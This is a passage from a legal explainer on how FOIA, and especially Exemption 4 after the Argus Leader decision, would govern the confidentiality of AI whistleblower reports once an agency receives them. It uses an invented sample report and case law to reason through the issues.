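# Keeping AI whistleblower reports confidential once a government body has received them

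## What is in a report and who can come to see it

An AI whistleblower report is an account of danger or wrongdoing at a company that develops AI, given by someone who works there to a person able to act on it, often a government official. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, a guide to drafting legislation, Ganz and Koch (2026) want employees to be able to report to an attorney general, state and federal agencies, the police and members of Congress. They reason that employees can spot risks a regulator would miss, because AI changes quickly and few outsiders understand it.

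An AI company employee who wants officials to take a technical warning seriously has to attach technical evidence. That evidence usually belongs to the company, may itself be dangerous, and tends to narrow the possible sources to the few people who had access to it. The public has no right to see it while only the company holds it, but once a government office receives it, anyone can file a records request for it. The office then has to work out what it may lawfully refuse to release and how to keep that material from leaking.

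### Three harms

The company can lose trade secrets, meaning information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a paper from a legal research group, describes the standard worry that if the law protected every disclosure about advanced models, a developer could obtain a rival's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) simply by hiring someone with access to them. An agency that handled a report carelessly could also let a rival obtain the weights. Once a competitor has learned a training method, a court cannot undo that, and the company bears the loss whether or not the accusation is true.

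Under the U.S. Code's *Exceptions to prohibitions* (2025), a person who discloses a trade secret to an official or an attorney is immune from liability under trade secret law only if the disclosure is made "in confidence" and solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee cannot report in confidence to an agency that accepts reports only through a public docket, so how an agency receives reports matters to the employee as well as to the company.

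Hazardous information is technical detail that could help someone cause serious harm. It overlaps with trade secrets, but some of it, such as a method for getting a model to assist with a pathogen, may have no commercial value. LawAI warns that a whistleblower law protecting disclosure to the public could make it easier for bad actors or foreign powers to reproduce a dangerous capability. Release under a records law would have the same effect. A company can agree to the release of its own old trade secrets, but it cannot consent to the release of hazardous information on behalf of the people it would endanger.

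Employees who report commonly fear dismissal, demotion, legal bills, and blacklisting across a whole field, according to *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. AI staff have more than usual to lose. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for engineers at the developer Anthropic, with 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. They add that many workers in the industry are not US citizens and depend on their employer for their visas.

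A recent case suggests that AI employees may lose their jobs if their employer thinks it knows who has been talking. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for what ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes as a "breach of trust". According to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion piece by Koch and two co-authors (2026), OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The researchers denied exceeding their job mandates, and one of them, Mikita Balesni, attributed the dismissal to talking too much with outside safety organisations. Twenty House Democrats later asked OpenAI's chief executive to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The dispute was about outside evaluators, and the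 two sides still disagree on the facts, so the case is not evidence that agencies leak.

### Who can ask for the report

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, lets any person request records from federal executive agencies. Barczewski (2024) explains in *The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)*, a legal overview written for Congress, that "any person" includes corporations, noncitizens and foreign governments. A rival developer can therefore request a whistleblower's report, and so can the company it accuses.

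FOIA covers records that an agency has created or obtained in the course of its official duties and controls when the request arrives. A report that an official has read and filed meets this definition, even though nobody in government wrote it. Moving the report to a private email account does not change this. In a 2016 case about the director of a White House science office, a federal appeals court held that records stay agency records when the official "takes them out the door". The Supreme Court had earlier held that FOIA does not cover documents that an agency could have obtained but never did. A whistleblower who sends company documents to an agency therefore brings them within FOIA.

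FOIA lets an agency withhold nine categories of information, called exemptions, but does not require it to. A requester who thinks the agency has misused an exemption can sue for the records. Exemption 4, which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information, is the obvious candidate for an AI company's documents.

Before 1966 agencies could withhold records "in the public interest" or for "good cause", and Congress concluded that officials were using those phrases to withhold almost anything. It replaced them with the list of exemptions, so officials no longer have the discretion to keep an AI safety report private just because it is sensitive. The public also has an interest in disclosure, because if an agency received a credible warning and did nothing, a records request may be the only way for anyone outside the agency to find out.

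Federal agencies received 1,707,197 Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requests in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). In about half of the requests they closed, agencies decided whether exemptions applied. Of those requests, 19 percent led to full release of the records, 75 percent to partial release, and 6 percent to complete refusal. The Department of Homeland Security handled about 60 percent of all requests, so these shares are a poor guide to what would happen to a file about an AI model. Still, agencies are much more likely to release a report with redactions than to withhold all of it.

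In the same figures, the two privacy exemptions made up 61 percent of all the exemptions that agencies cited, and Exemption 4 made up less than 1 percent. So many of the FOIA officers who will redact these reports probably have long practice in blacking out names but little in judging what a training method is worth to a competitor. They are also short-staffed. OGIS, the office that mediates FOIA disputes, reports in *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) that full-time FOIA staff at the Cabinet departments and ten independent agencies fell by 16 percent in a year, while backlogs there grew by 27 percent.

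FOIA covers only the federal executive branch, not Congress or state governments. A report to a state attorney general, or to California's Office of Emergency Services, comes under that state's public records law, which is its equivalent of FOIA and has its own exemptions. Every state has such a law, according to the Department of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA)* page.

FOIA covers some White House offices but not others. Barczewski notes that courts have treated the Office of Management and Budget as an agency under FOIA because it has substantial authority of its own, but have excluded the National Security Council because it only advises and assists the President. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), officials at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, a division of the Commerce Department, were recently asked to report informally to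 a White House office. If that office is purely advisory, and the officials passed a whistleblower's report to it, anyone could still request Commerce's copy under FOIA, but not the White House's.

### A sample report

In this invented example, an engineer works at a frontier developer, which California's AI safety law SB 53 defines as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The engineer learns that the company skipped a required safety test, then sends a government office a 12-page report in five parts. The ratings are rough judgements of how much damage publishing each part could do.

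| Part of the invented report | Pages | Loss of trade secrets | Spread of hazardous information | Exposure of the employee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Statement that the company skipped a required safety test | 1 | Little | None | Some |
| (b) Table of test results showing dangerous biological capability | 2 | Some | Some | Some |
| (c) The prompts that drew out that capability | 3 | Little | High | Some |
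| (d) Description of the training method | 4 | High | Some | Some |
| (e) Internal messages with names | 2 | Little | None | High |

Part (d) is a classic trade secret. A competitor could copy the method instead of doing its own research. A hostile government could use it to build a similar model, which is why this part is also marked as a hazard. Part (c) contains the prompts that got the model to give dangerous biological help, and anyone with access to the model could try them. They may be the most dangerous pages in the file, but they probably have little commercial value to a competitor, so an exemption designed for commercial information fits them badly.

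Part (b) lies in between. A reader of the results learns which dangerous tasks the model can help with, though not how to make it do so. The company would certainly like to keep the table private, but information that would embarrass a company doesn't necessarily have commercial value. In FOIA cases, the federal appeals court in Washington also uses a "common law" meaning of "trade secret" that is narrower than the ordinary definition, according to the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4.

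Every part carries some risk to the engineer. The names in part (e) are the most obvious risk, and they include colleagues who never chose to report anything. Blacking out the names would not be enough. If only six people knew that the company had skipped the test, the single page of part (a) narrows the search to those six. If only two of them could open the training documents, part (d) narrows it to two. An official who checks each page separately for names could clear all 12 pages and still reveal who the engineer is.

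The case for publishing part (a) is also the strongest. It contains no method or recipe, and it is the part that would let the public ask what the agency did about the warning. Part (a) matters to the engineer's legal position too, since the trade secret immunity depends on a suspected violation of law. If the test was "required" only by the company's internal policy, the immunity may not protect the engineer for sending part (d).

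### What four federal agencies promise

GAO compared what four federal agencies offer the people who report to them: the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Its summary table has a "Yes" for all four under confidentiality, but the notes and interviews show that confidentiality differs among them.

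| Agency | Whose identity it keeps confidential | Does it take anonymous reports? | How the name may still come out |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS | People who report tax violations | Yes, but not claims for an award | The person has to testify as a witness |
| SEC | People who report securities violations | Yes, through an attorney | A court or administrative proceeding requires the documents, or the SEC pursues a retaliation case |
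| OSHA | Only certain witnesses who are not the complainant | Not for retaliation complaints | The witness testifies; the complainant has no confidentiality to begin with |
| FTC | People who submit confidential complaints | Yes | Litigation reveals the identity or the text of the complaint |

OSHA's whistleblower program offers confidentiality only to non-management witnesses who help its investigators. The program investigates whether an employer punished someone for reporting, and it cannot examine a dismissal without discussing the person dismissed. An AI engineer who reported in secret, was fired anyway and then complained to OSHA would therefore have to give their name.

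GAO chose the four agencies by judgement to represent different kinds of program, and none of them works mainly on AI safety. An employee of an AI company would probably have to frame a warning as a securities matter for the SEC or as consumer deception for the FTC. The FTC accepts confidential complaints but has no statutory power to protect complainants from retaliation. The comparison also covers only the discloser's identity, not what an agency would do with a training method or a set of dangerous prompts. Ganz and Koch ask recipients to have systems that keep both the identity and the information confidential.

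Some of the practices that GAO describes would suit AI reports well. The IRS keeps the discloser's details in a claim file separate from the examination files, and its staff may reveal a discloser's existence only to colleagues who need to know. In litigation, the FTC typically argues that only outside counsel should see a confidential discloser's identity, which would keep the name from the company's own managers.

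Strict secrecy can also hurt the whistleblower it is meant to protect. A tax whistleblower who suffers retaliation can complain to the Department of Labor, but the IRS is not allowed to confirm to the department that the person gave it information. The IRS Whistleblower Office has asked Congress to change this in every annual report since fiscal 2021.

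## How Exemption 4 has worked since the 2019 Argus Leader decision

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets, as well as commercial or financial information that an agency got from a person, if that information is "privileged or confidential". If a requester sues, the agency must prove that the document it withheld falls into one of these two categories. For 45 years, this was hard to prove because most courts treated business information as confidential only if its release was likely to cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in 2019, so agencies can now withhold much more of what companies keep private. Since then, lower courts have found other limits in a 2016 amendment to FOIA and in the meaning of "commercial".

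### The two branches

Courts have used two definitions of "trade secret". The older one, from a 1939 legal treatise, the Restatement of Torts, covers any formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who lack it. According to the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4, courts almost universally accepted a definition this broad until 1983. That year the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, adopted a narrower definition, under which a trade secret is a "secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that is used to make or process goods for trade and results from innovation or substantial effort. It must also relate directly to the productive process.

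Each federal appeals court, or circuit, sets precedent only for the trial courts in its own territory. The Tenth Circuit adopted the narrow definition in 1990, reasoning that the broad one would leave the second branch with nothing to cover. In practice, the narrow definition gives much more protection to information about how a company makes a product than to facts about what the product does. Courts have accepted drug formulas and the blueprints for a 1935 aircraft as trade secrets, but in 2001 the D.C. Circuit refused to accept information about the features and performance of airbags. On that reasoning, the training method in part (d) of the sample report is more likely to qualify as a trade secret than the test results in part (b).

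Most Exemption 4 litigation is about the second branch, which covers commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from a "person" and that is privileged or confidential. "Person" includes companies, state governments and foreign agencies but excludes the federal government. An agency's own analysis therefore falls outside the exemption, though an official's summary of a company's data can still qualify. "Privileged" has mostly meant lawyer-client communications, and few cases depend on it. "Confidential" has caused far more disputes, because FOIA does not define it.

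### The harm test and its exception

The D.C. Circuit defined "confidential" in 1974 in *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Morton*, a case about businesses with concessions in national parks. Commercial information was confidential if its release was likely to make it harder for the government to obtain necessary information in future, or to substantially harm the supplier's competitive position. Later decisions added a third ground, for releases that would make a government program less effective. The court based its test on what it took to be Congress's purpose, and other appeals courts adopted versions of the test.

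The test was demanding because the only harm to the submitter that counted was competitive harm. A company did not qualify if disclosure would lose it customers but no rival would use its information. Proving the harm could also take years. *National Parks* went back to the trial court for days of hearings, returned to the appeals court, and went back again for more evidence about two concession holders.

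In 1992 the D.C. Circuit reconsidered the *National Parks* test in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a case about safety reports that a nonprofit institute of nuclear power companies had given to the regulator. The court kept the test, mainly out of respect for precedent, but confined it to information that the government required someone to submit. If a submitter had provided information voluntarily, the agency could withhold it by showing only that the submitter would not customarily release it to the public.

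This makes some practical sense, since a company that volunteers information can stop doing so. But it meant that the same safety data could be exempt if a company offered it and public if a regulator demanded it.

### The food-stamp case

The Supreme Court ended all this in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). The case began when the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, sent a FOIA request to the Department of Agriculture, which runs the national food-stamp program. The paper wanted the names and addresses of all participating stores and the amount each store redeemed in food stamps each year from fiscal 2005 to 2010. Its reporter was investigating possible fraud, according to *Narrowing FOIA's Exemption for Business Secrets* (2024), by the law professor Deepa Varadarajan. The department released the names and addresses of more than 321,000 retailers but withheld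 the redemption figures, according to *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, which the Department of Justice issued to agencies in October 2019.

At first the Department of Agriculture relied mainly on a separate law that protects some food-stamp data. The Eighth Circuit ruled in 2014 that this law did not cover the figures, so the department then relied on Exemption 4. The trial court held a two-day trial on competitive harm.

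Witnesses for the department testified that retailers choose sites for new stores with the help of models of consumer behaviour, and that estimating competitors' sales for those models takes time and money. Actual sales figures would make the models more accurate and could show a new entrant where food-stamp customers already shop. The newspaper called no fact witnesses. It argued only that the harm would not be substantial, and did not dispute that stores kept the figures private or that the figures mattered to competition. The judge found that competition in the grocery business was "fierce" and that release might do some harm, but the evidence did not show substantial harm, so the judge ordered the department to release the data.

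The Department of Agriculture decided not to appeal. The Food Marketing Institute, a trade association of grocery retailers, intervened and lost at the Eighth Circuit. It then took the case to the Supreme Court, which ruled 6 to 3 in its favor on June 24, 2019.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, asked what "confidential" ordinarily meant when Congress passed FOIA in 1966. Dictionaries of the time defined it as "private" or "secret", which suggested two possible conditions. The first is that the person sharing the information customarily keeps it private, or at least closely held, and the second is that the recipient gives some assurance of keeping it secret. Gorsuch thought the first condition must always hold, because information that its owner shares freely is hardly confidential. The grocers met both conditions, since only small groups usually saw the figures even inside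 their companies, and the government had long promised retailers to keep them private.

Neither the dictionaries nor the early court decisions mentioned competitive harm. According to Gorsuch, the D.C. Circuit invented that requirement in 1974 when it turned to the legislative history before studying the text, then relied on testimony about a different bill that Congress never enacted. The House and Senate reports on FOIA itself described Exemption 4 as covering information that a business would not customarily make public. The majority also saw no reason to give "confidential" two very different meanings, as *Critical Mass* had done.

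The newspaper's first fallback argument was that Congress might have approved of the harm test, since it had used similar wording in later statutes while the test was in force. Gorsuch answered that Congress had never re-enacted Exemption 4 itself. The newspaper's second was that courts should read FOIA's exemptions narrowly, and Gorsuch replied that an exemption deserves a "fair reading" like any other provision.

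The Court held that commercial or financial information is confidential "at least where" its owner customarily and actually treats it as private and provides it to the government under an assurance of privacy.

Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Sonia Sotomayor, agreed that the *National Parks* harm test was too strict, but wanted to keep a milder version. An agency would have to show that release would cause genuine harm to the economic or business interests of the information's owner. The harm would not have to be substantial or come from competitors, but embarrassment alone would not be enough. Breyer argued that private treatment alone could not justify secrecy, since people do not file FOIA requests for information that is already public. He feared that officials would withhold records out of "convenience, skittishness, or bureaucratic inertia". Gorsuch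 replied that neither side in the case had asked for this test, and that the definitions Breyer cited came from the classification of national security secrets.

### Was the Court right?

Varadarajan objects that the new test defers too much to companies' habits of secrecy. Companies usually keep bad news private, so a test that depends on whether they kept information private can protect evidence of environmental damage, health risks or poor oversight by the agency itself. She gives examples of records that journalists and watchdog groups have sought, including Boeing's submissions to the Federal Aviation Administration after two crashes of its 737 Max, and injury data from Amazon warehouses. In 2019 The Counter, a publication about food, reported a similar worry that requesters, who used to have a reasonable chance of overturning redactions in court, might now lose if a company simply says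 the information was secret.

The argument for the ruling rests mainly on the statute's text. Exemption 4 contains no harm requirement, and even the dissenters rejected the harm test that lower courts had been applying. Stewart Fried, a lawyer who had filed a brief for a retailers' association, told The Counter that the decision restored the plain meaning of "confidential". Fenster notes in *Opinion analysis* that the majority considered only the text, while the dissent appealed to FOIA's general purpose of broad disclosure. If courts should follow ordinary meaning wherever it is clear, it is up to Congress to address Varadarajan's complaint. The Open and Responsive Government Act of 2019, a Senate bill to restore the old standard, did not pass.

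There is also a practical case for the decision, because it is much easier for a FOIA officer to find out whether a company keeps something private than to predict how disclosing it would affect a market. Gorsuch added that companies are more likely to cooperate with the government if they trust it with their data. This is a good reason to protect information that companies volunteer, but it is weak when the law requires them to submit it.

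### The Justice Department's three questions

The Department of Justice, which advises other agencies on FOIA, turned the ruling into a short procedure. Its *Step-by-Step Guide for Determining if Commercial or Financial Information is Confidential* has FOIA officers ask whether the submitter customarily keeps the information private, then whether the government gave an express or implied assurance of confidentiality. If there was no assurance, the officer asks whether the government had indicated that it would publish the information.

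| Does the submitter keep the information private? | What did the government indicate at the time? | Is it confidential? |
|---|---|---|
| No | Anything | No |
| Yes | That it would protect the information | Yes |
| Yes | Nothing either way | Yes |
| Yes | That it would publish the information | No, unless there are sufficient "countervailing factors" |

For the first question, the Department of Justice allows an agency to rely on its own knowledge, the records themselves or the submitter's answers. When there are too many submitters to ask, as with the 321,000 retailers, industry representatives can describe the usual practice.

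Some courts have since asked for better proof than this. In a 2022 ruling included in the Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4, a federal judge in Washington would not accept the Department of Agriculture's impressions of how an industry viewed some information, and wanted evidence that the owners themselves kept it private. In 2021, the Tenth Circuit rejected a FOIA officer's sworn statement because its evidence on confidentiality was almost entirely hearsay. Judges look at whether the company limits access internally, marks its documents, uses confidentiality agreements, and has already disclosed the information. In one case, a street address did not qualify as confidential because the business had listed it on its own website.

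An express assurance can be a direct message to the submitter, a notice on an agency's website or a regulation. An implied assurance depends on context, under a test that the Department of Justice adapted from *Landano*, a 1993 Supreme Court case about the FBI's confidential sources. An agency that has protected a certain kind of record for years has in effect assured submitters that it will keep doing so. If it has usually released such records, a submitter would normally need an express assurance.

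The third row of the table matters most to an agency that has no policy. If the agency was silent, the company's own practice is enough, so the procedure leans towards withholding. The last row is harder to apply. Inside Government Contracts' *DOJ Issues New Guidance for Treatment of Confidential Information* (2019) pointed out that the department did not explain which countervailing factors would let an agency withhold information it had warned it would publish.

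### Does the government have to promise secrecy?

The Supreme Court did not decide whether private information loses its protection if the government gives no assurance that it will keep the information private. The Justice Department advises agencies, as a matter of sound practice, to consider both whether the submitter keeps the information private and whether the government gave such an assurance. It treats the government's silence as enough for protection, but its guidance does not bind judges.

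Lower courts have mostly avoided deciding whether Exemption 4 requires the government to have assured the submitter of confidentiality. According to the Department of Justice's survey of the cases, several judges of the federal trial court in Washington treat an assurance as one factor among others, and one wrote in 2022 that the D.C. Circuit does not require it as a separate element. But another judge of that court began a 2020 opinion from the premise that Exemption 4 could apply only if the agency had given some assurance. In 2019, a judge in California avoided ruling on the requirement by assuming it existed and then finding an implied assurance. The Ninth Circuit could have considered the issue in a 2025 case but decided the case on the meaning of "commercial". An agency that wants to be safe should therefore make its assurance explicit and keep a record of it.

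There is much more agreement about cases in which the government told submitters that it would publish their information. The Department of Labor lost a case in 2020 because it had announced that it would post the requested information online. In 2021 a federal judge in California read a loan application form's references to the Privacy Act and FOIA as a warning that some information might become public, and found that the agency had given no assurance of confidentiality, express or implied. A standard paragraph about FOIA on an agency's reporting form could have the same effect.

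### The foreseeable-harm requirement

Congress added a harm requirement to FOIA in the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, three years before *Argus Leader*. An agency may withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees that disclosure would harm an interest that the exemption protects, or if another law prohibits disclosure. The rule applies to requests made after June 30, 2016. The *Argus Leader* request was older, and the Supreme Court did not mention the act. Varadarajan points out that the Justice Department did not mention it in its October 2019 guidance either, but Attorney General Merrick Garland stressed the requirement in new guidelines in 2022.

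The effect of the 2016 requirement depends on which interest Exemption 4 protects, and in late 2019 two trial courts disagreed about that. In a case about defence contractors' dealings with small businesses, a California judge held that the exemption protects the privacy of the information itself. On that view, releasing private information always harms the protected interest, so the requirement adds nothing. In a case about border wall contracts, a Washington judge borrowed Breyer's standard and required the agency to explain how disclosure would harm a protected interest, for example by doing genuine harm to the submitter's economic or business interests and so discouraging others from submitting similar information.

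The Second Circuit, in New York, was the first appeals court to choose between them, in *Seife v. FDA* (2022). Charles Seife, a science writer and journalism professor, had asked the Food and Drug Administration for documents, including clinical study reports, on a muscular dystrophy drug made by Sarepta Therapeutics. Several agency reviewers had unanimously recommended against approving the drug because of deficiencies in the company's studies, but the head of the agency's drug centre overrode them and the commissioner upheld the approval. The agency redacted parts of the clinical study reports under Exemption 4.

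The Second Circuit held that Exemption 4 protects the submitter's commercial or financial interests, and that the agency must foresee harm to those interests. The harm does not have to be substantial. The court rejected the California judge's reading because that reading would give the 2016 act no effect.

Seife still lost because the court found that the agency's side had explained in reasonably specific detail how release would hurt Sarepta's business. The court also noted that FOIA has no exception for disclosures that might serve public health. Varadarajan sees *Seife* as a promising way to limit *Argus Leader*, and the decision should help when release would do a company no real commercial damage. It helps much less when the evidence of a regulator's mistake is also valuable technical data, because the court does not weigh the public's interest against the company's loss.

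Agencies sometimes fail the test. In 2022 a judge in Washington accepted in principle that the Federal Communications Commission might fear competitive harm and less candour from companies, but found its explanation too vague. Withholding is easier to defend when the information describes specific business methods. In August 2026 a trial court upheld the withholding of parts of an accounting methodology and a production plan that Tyson Foods had submitted to get approval for climate-friendly beef labels, according to LAW.co's *Environmental Working Group v. Food Safety and Inspection Service* (2026). The court found that the information was exempt both as trade secrets and as confidential commercial information, and that competitive harm from disclosure was reasonably foreseeable.

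The 2016 act's exception for disclosures "prohibited by law" may let agencies avoid the harm test. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for officials to disclose many kinds of business information without legal authority, and before 2019 the D.C. Circuit held that this act covered at least everything in Exemption 4. If that is still true, an agency could argue that it never has to show harm for Exemption 4 material. But *Argus Leader* widened Exemption 4, so the exemption may now cover information that the Trade Secrets Act does not. The Department of Justice describes the match between the two as uncertain, and courts in at least two recent cases declined to decide the question.

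### What counts as commercial

A requester who concedes that information is private can still argue that it isn't commercial. Few requesters made this argument before 2019, because the harm test gave them a stronger one, and courts tended to treat any record as commercial if the submitter had a "commercial interest" in it. Two appeals courts have since read "commercial" more strictly.

The first case concerned the companies that supplied pentobarbital for federal executions. The Bureau of Prisons withheld anything that could identify them, and a trial judge accepted that they might lose business from bad publicity. The D.C. Circuit (2023) reversed that ruling and sent the case back. As Varadarajan explains, the court held that information must be commercial "in and of itself", so it must relate to exchanging goods or services or making a profit. A supplier's name does not become commercial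 just because people may be angry to learn it. If it did, the government and a contractor could hide anything embarrassing by agreeing to keep it secret.

In *Center for Investigative Reporting v. United States Department of Labor* (2025), the Ninth Circuit considered workforce diversity reports, in which federal contractors had to count their employees each year by job category, sex, and race or ethnicity. The department had withheld 16,755 reports filed by 4,141 contractors that objected to their release. The court held that information is commercial if someone made it to be bought and sold, or if it describes an exchange of goods or services for profit.

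The department's best example was Allied Universal, a company that sells security guards' hours. The department argued that the number of guards the company employs reveals how much it can sell. The Ninth Circuit answered that a reader could not work out the company's sales or profits from the headcount alone, because the reports gave no schedules, wages or work locations. The ruling was a clear win for the requesters, but their request had reached the responsible office in August 2019, and the Department of Labor (2026) did not send most of the disputed reports, 16,771 by its own count, until February 2026.

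Some safety information still counts as commercial under these rulings. The Ninth Circuit's list of information that courts have accepted as commercial includes "documentation of the health and safety experience" of a company's products, which counts because it describes the goods on sale. But in 2021 one federal judge in New York held that consumer complaints about young people using Juul e-cigarettes were not commercial, and another held the same about the design and repair of Volkswagen's compliance program. In 2018 a judge in Washington had ruled that information about a different company's compliance program was commercial, because the company had a commercial interest in it. That reasoning has looked weaker since the pentobarbital case.

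Requesters can also challenge several elements of the exemption in one suit. The Sixth Circuit decided such a case against the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, in May 2026. The issues included whether information was commercial, whether the agency had obtained it from a person, and whether it was confidential, according to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026).

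## Applying Exemption 4 to a report sent by an employee

In most Exemption 4 cases, the business that owns the information also gave it to the government, as when a grocer reports its food-stamp sales or a drug maker files its clinical data. When an engineer sends an AI company's documents to an agency, the company still owns the information but did not choose to share it, and may not know that anyone has. Courts do not appear to have ruled on an AI whistleblower's report, or on how the exemption applies to internal documents that an employee took to an agency without permission. An official who receives such a report has to reason from cases about other kinds of informants.

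### The plywood complaints

The closest precedent began in the 1970s, when the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated a plywood futures contract traded on the Board of Trade of the City of Chicago after receiving complaints about the contract's delivery terms. The commission interviewed people who used the contract, and at least some of them spoke on the understanding that it would keep their identities confidential. When it asked the Board to respond to these unnamed "trade sources", the Board filed a FOIA request for their names and supporting data. The commission released the documents without the identifying details, and a trial court ordered it to release those details too.

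In *Board of Trade of the City of Chicago* (1980), Judge Robinson, writing for the D.C. Circuit, told the trial court to reconsider Exemption 4. He rejected the Board's argument that the exemption covers only what sources reveal about their own business, finding no such limit in the text. The complaints in this case were about the Board's business, but information about a third party can qualify if it is commercial and confidential.

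The Department of Justice's guide to Exemption 4 lists similar later cases. In one from 1982, the Fifth Circuit considered an Exemption 4 claim on behalf of borrowers, although lenders had supplied the loan agreements.

The engineer's report should count as "obtained from a person". Federal administrative law defines "person" to include an individual, and the exemption's wording does not require that individual to have had permission to hand over the documents.

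The plywood case settles little else. The trade sources were market users giving their own opinions, not employees supplying internal files. Robinson left the trial court to decide whether the complaints were commercial and confidential. In 2019, the Supreme Court dropped the confidentiality test that applied when the case was decided.

Agencies have also protected insiders' allegations without using Exemption 4. In 1987 the NRC, the federal nuclear regulator, answered a request for records about a former plant employee who had alleged, among other things, that someone threw away original quality-assurance documents. It released some records and withheld others under Exemptions 5, 6 and 7, which cover internal government deliberations, personal privacy and law enforcement. In a 1988 response concerning an alleged false statement by a Kansas utility's management, it released edited interviews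 and relied on Exemptions 6 and 7 (NRC, 2020). The catalogue entries for these two responses don't mention Exemption 4, though two old files are weak evidence of general practice.

### Notes and analysis by agency staff

If the engineer talks to an official instead of sending documents, the official's notes may still qualify because the information in them came from the engineer. In 2003 a federal judge in California held that information about power plants was "obtained from a person" when staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission had gathered it by interviewing the companies' employees or representatives.

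The same principle helped the Federal Aviation Administration after two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. In *Flyers Rights Education Fund, Inc. et al v. Federal Aviation Administration*, Judge Kollar-Kotelly (2021) considered a request for records of the agency's review of the plane's design changes. She accepted that some of the agency's own comments counted as obtained from Boeing, because they contained Boeing's information or would let a reader work it out. The D.C. Circuit affirmed in 2023.

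Exemption 4 does not protect an official's own conclusions. In 1999, a federal court refused to let the government use the exemption to withhold its audit of a hospital's Medicare billing, because the audit included the agency's own analysis, not just a summary of the hospital's data. An official's view that the engineer seems credible, or that the law required the skipped test, would fall outside the exemption for the same reason. Recording such views on a separate page from the engineer's account helps, because an agency that claims a whole staff document came from a company may have to explain how every part of it did.

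Tests that the agency runs itself are harder to classify. In 1969 a judge ruled that the results of the Veterans Administration's hearing-aid tests did not come from a person, because only the devices had come from outside the agency. In 2004, however, the Ninth Circuit ruled that inspectors' observations of raisins at a producer's plant, including their colour and sugar content, did come from a person. If officials tried the engineer's prompts on a publicly available model and recorded the answers, those records would seem closer to the hearing-aid results.

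### Whose secrecy counts

In *Argus Leader* the Supreme Court held that information is confidential if its "owner" treats it as private, but it also referred to "the person imparting it". The grocers in that case were both owners and submitters, so the Court had no reason to choose between the two. The Department of Justice's 2019 guidance used the second phrase and explained it as "i.e., the submitter". In 2021 a judge in Washington wrote that the binding test there still depends on whether "the person from whom it was obtained" would customarily release such information.

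When a whistleblower sends the report, the case could depend on whose attitude toward confidentiality counts. Suppose the engineer would be happy for a newspaper to publish the whole report. If the engineer's attitude counts, the training method in part (d) of the sample report isn't confidential, and a competitor can get it through a FOIA request.

The owner's practice is the better test. The holding uses the word "owner", and the other reading would let any employee end a company's protection by mailing a file to the government. *Exemption 4*, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's overview for people who request records, says that in *Seife*, the drug-trial case, the Second Circuit also described confidential information as information not disclosed "by the person to whom it belongs". In 2022, a judge required the Army to ask individual copyright holders whether they kept their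 material private.

The Tenth Circuit's decision in the case about blueprints for a 1935 aircraft gives some support to the opposite view. The court wrote that documents stop being secret once "the submitter or owner" lets the government release them. Read literally, that would allow the engineer, as the submitter, to permit release. But the permission in that case came from a company in the chain of ownership, and a court would probably hesitate to extend the rule to someone with no authority over the documents.

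The foreseeable-harm requirement raises the same problem. Justice Breyer, dissenting in part in *Argus Leader*, wrote of harm to "an owner's" business interests. The judge in the border wall case used his phrase but changed "an owner's" to "[the submitter's]", and *Seife* also refers to the submitter's interests. Disclosure could badly hurt a whistleblower, but losing a job is not the commercial harm judges have looked for under Exemption 4. An agency defending the redactions should therefore describe the damage to the company and explain why the company's interests are the relevant ones.

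### Whether a promise to the engineer is enough

It isn't settled whether Exemption 4 applies only if the government promised confidentiality. If such a promise is required, the company may have difficulty relying on the exemption, because the agency made its promise to the engineer without the company's knowledge.

The Supreme Court described this possible condition as requiring "the party receiving" the information to give some assurance that it will stay secret. An agency that promised the engineer secrecy has given that assurance. A requester could reply that, as Gorsuch noted, such assurances encourage companies to cooperate with the government, but the AI company did not cooperate and no promise influenced what it did. The first argument seems stronger to the extent that the promise is meant to encourage people to come forward, since the engineer may need that encouragement more than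 a grocer does.

A more practical problem is that the agency's promise may not cover the report's contents. The plywood interviewees had an understanding that covered their identities, and the commission later released their criticisms. Many whistleblower programs likewise promise to protect a name without mentioning the attachments. An agency could avoid this problem by promising, as far as the law allows, to keep private the sender's identity and any confidential business information in the report, including information that belongs to someone else.

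Past dealings with the company might also serve as an implied assurance of confidentiality. According to a summary of the 737 MAX case on Midpage, a legal research site, the FAA relied partly on its longstanding practice of keeping Boeing's information confidential. An agency that already protects test results submitted by AI developers can argue that it should also protect the same kind of results when an employee sends them.

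If an agency's intake form warns that submissions may be published, the warning can end their confidentiality. When an employee sent the documents, the AI company could fairly reply that it never saw the warning and could not have withheld them, but the agency would do better to fix the form than to test that argument in court.

### Is a safety failure commercial information?

Even if the company agrees that it kept the skipped test private, Exemption 4 does not cover that information unless it is "commercial or financial".

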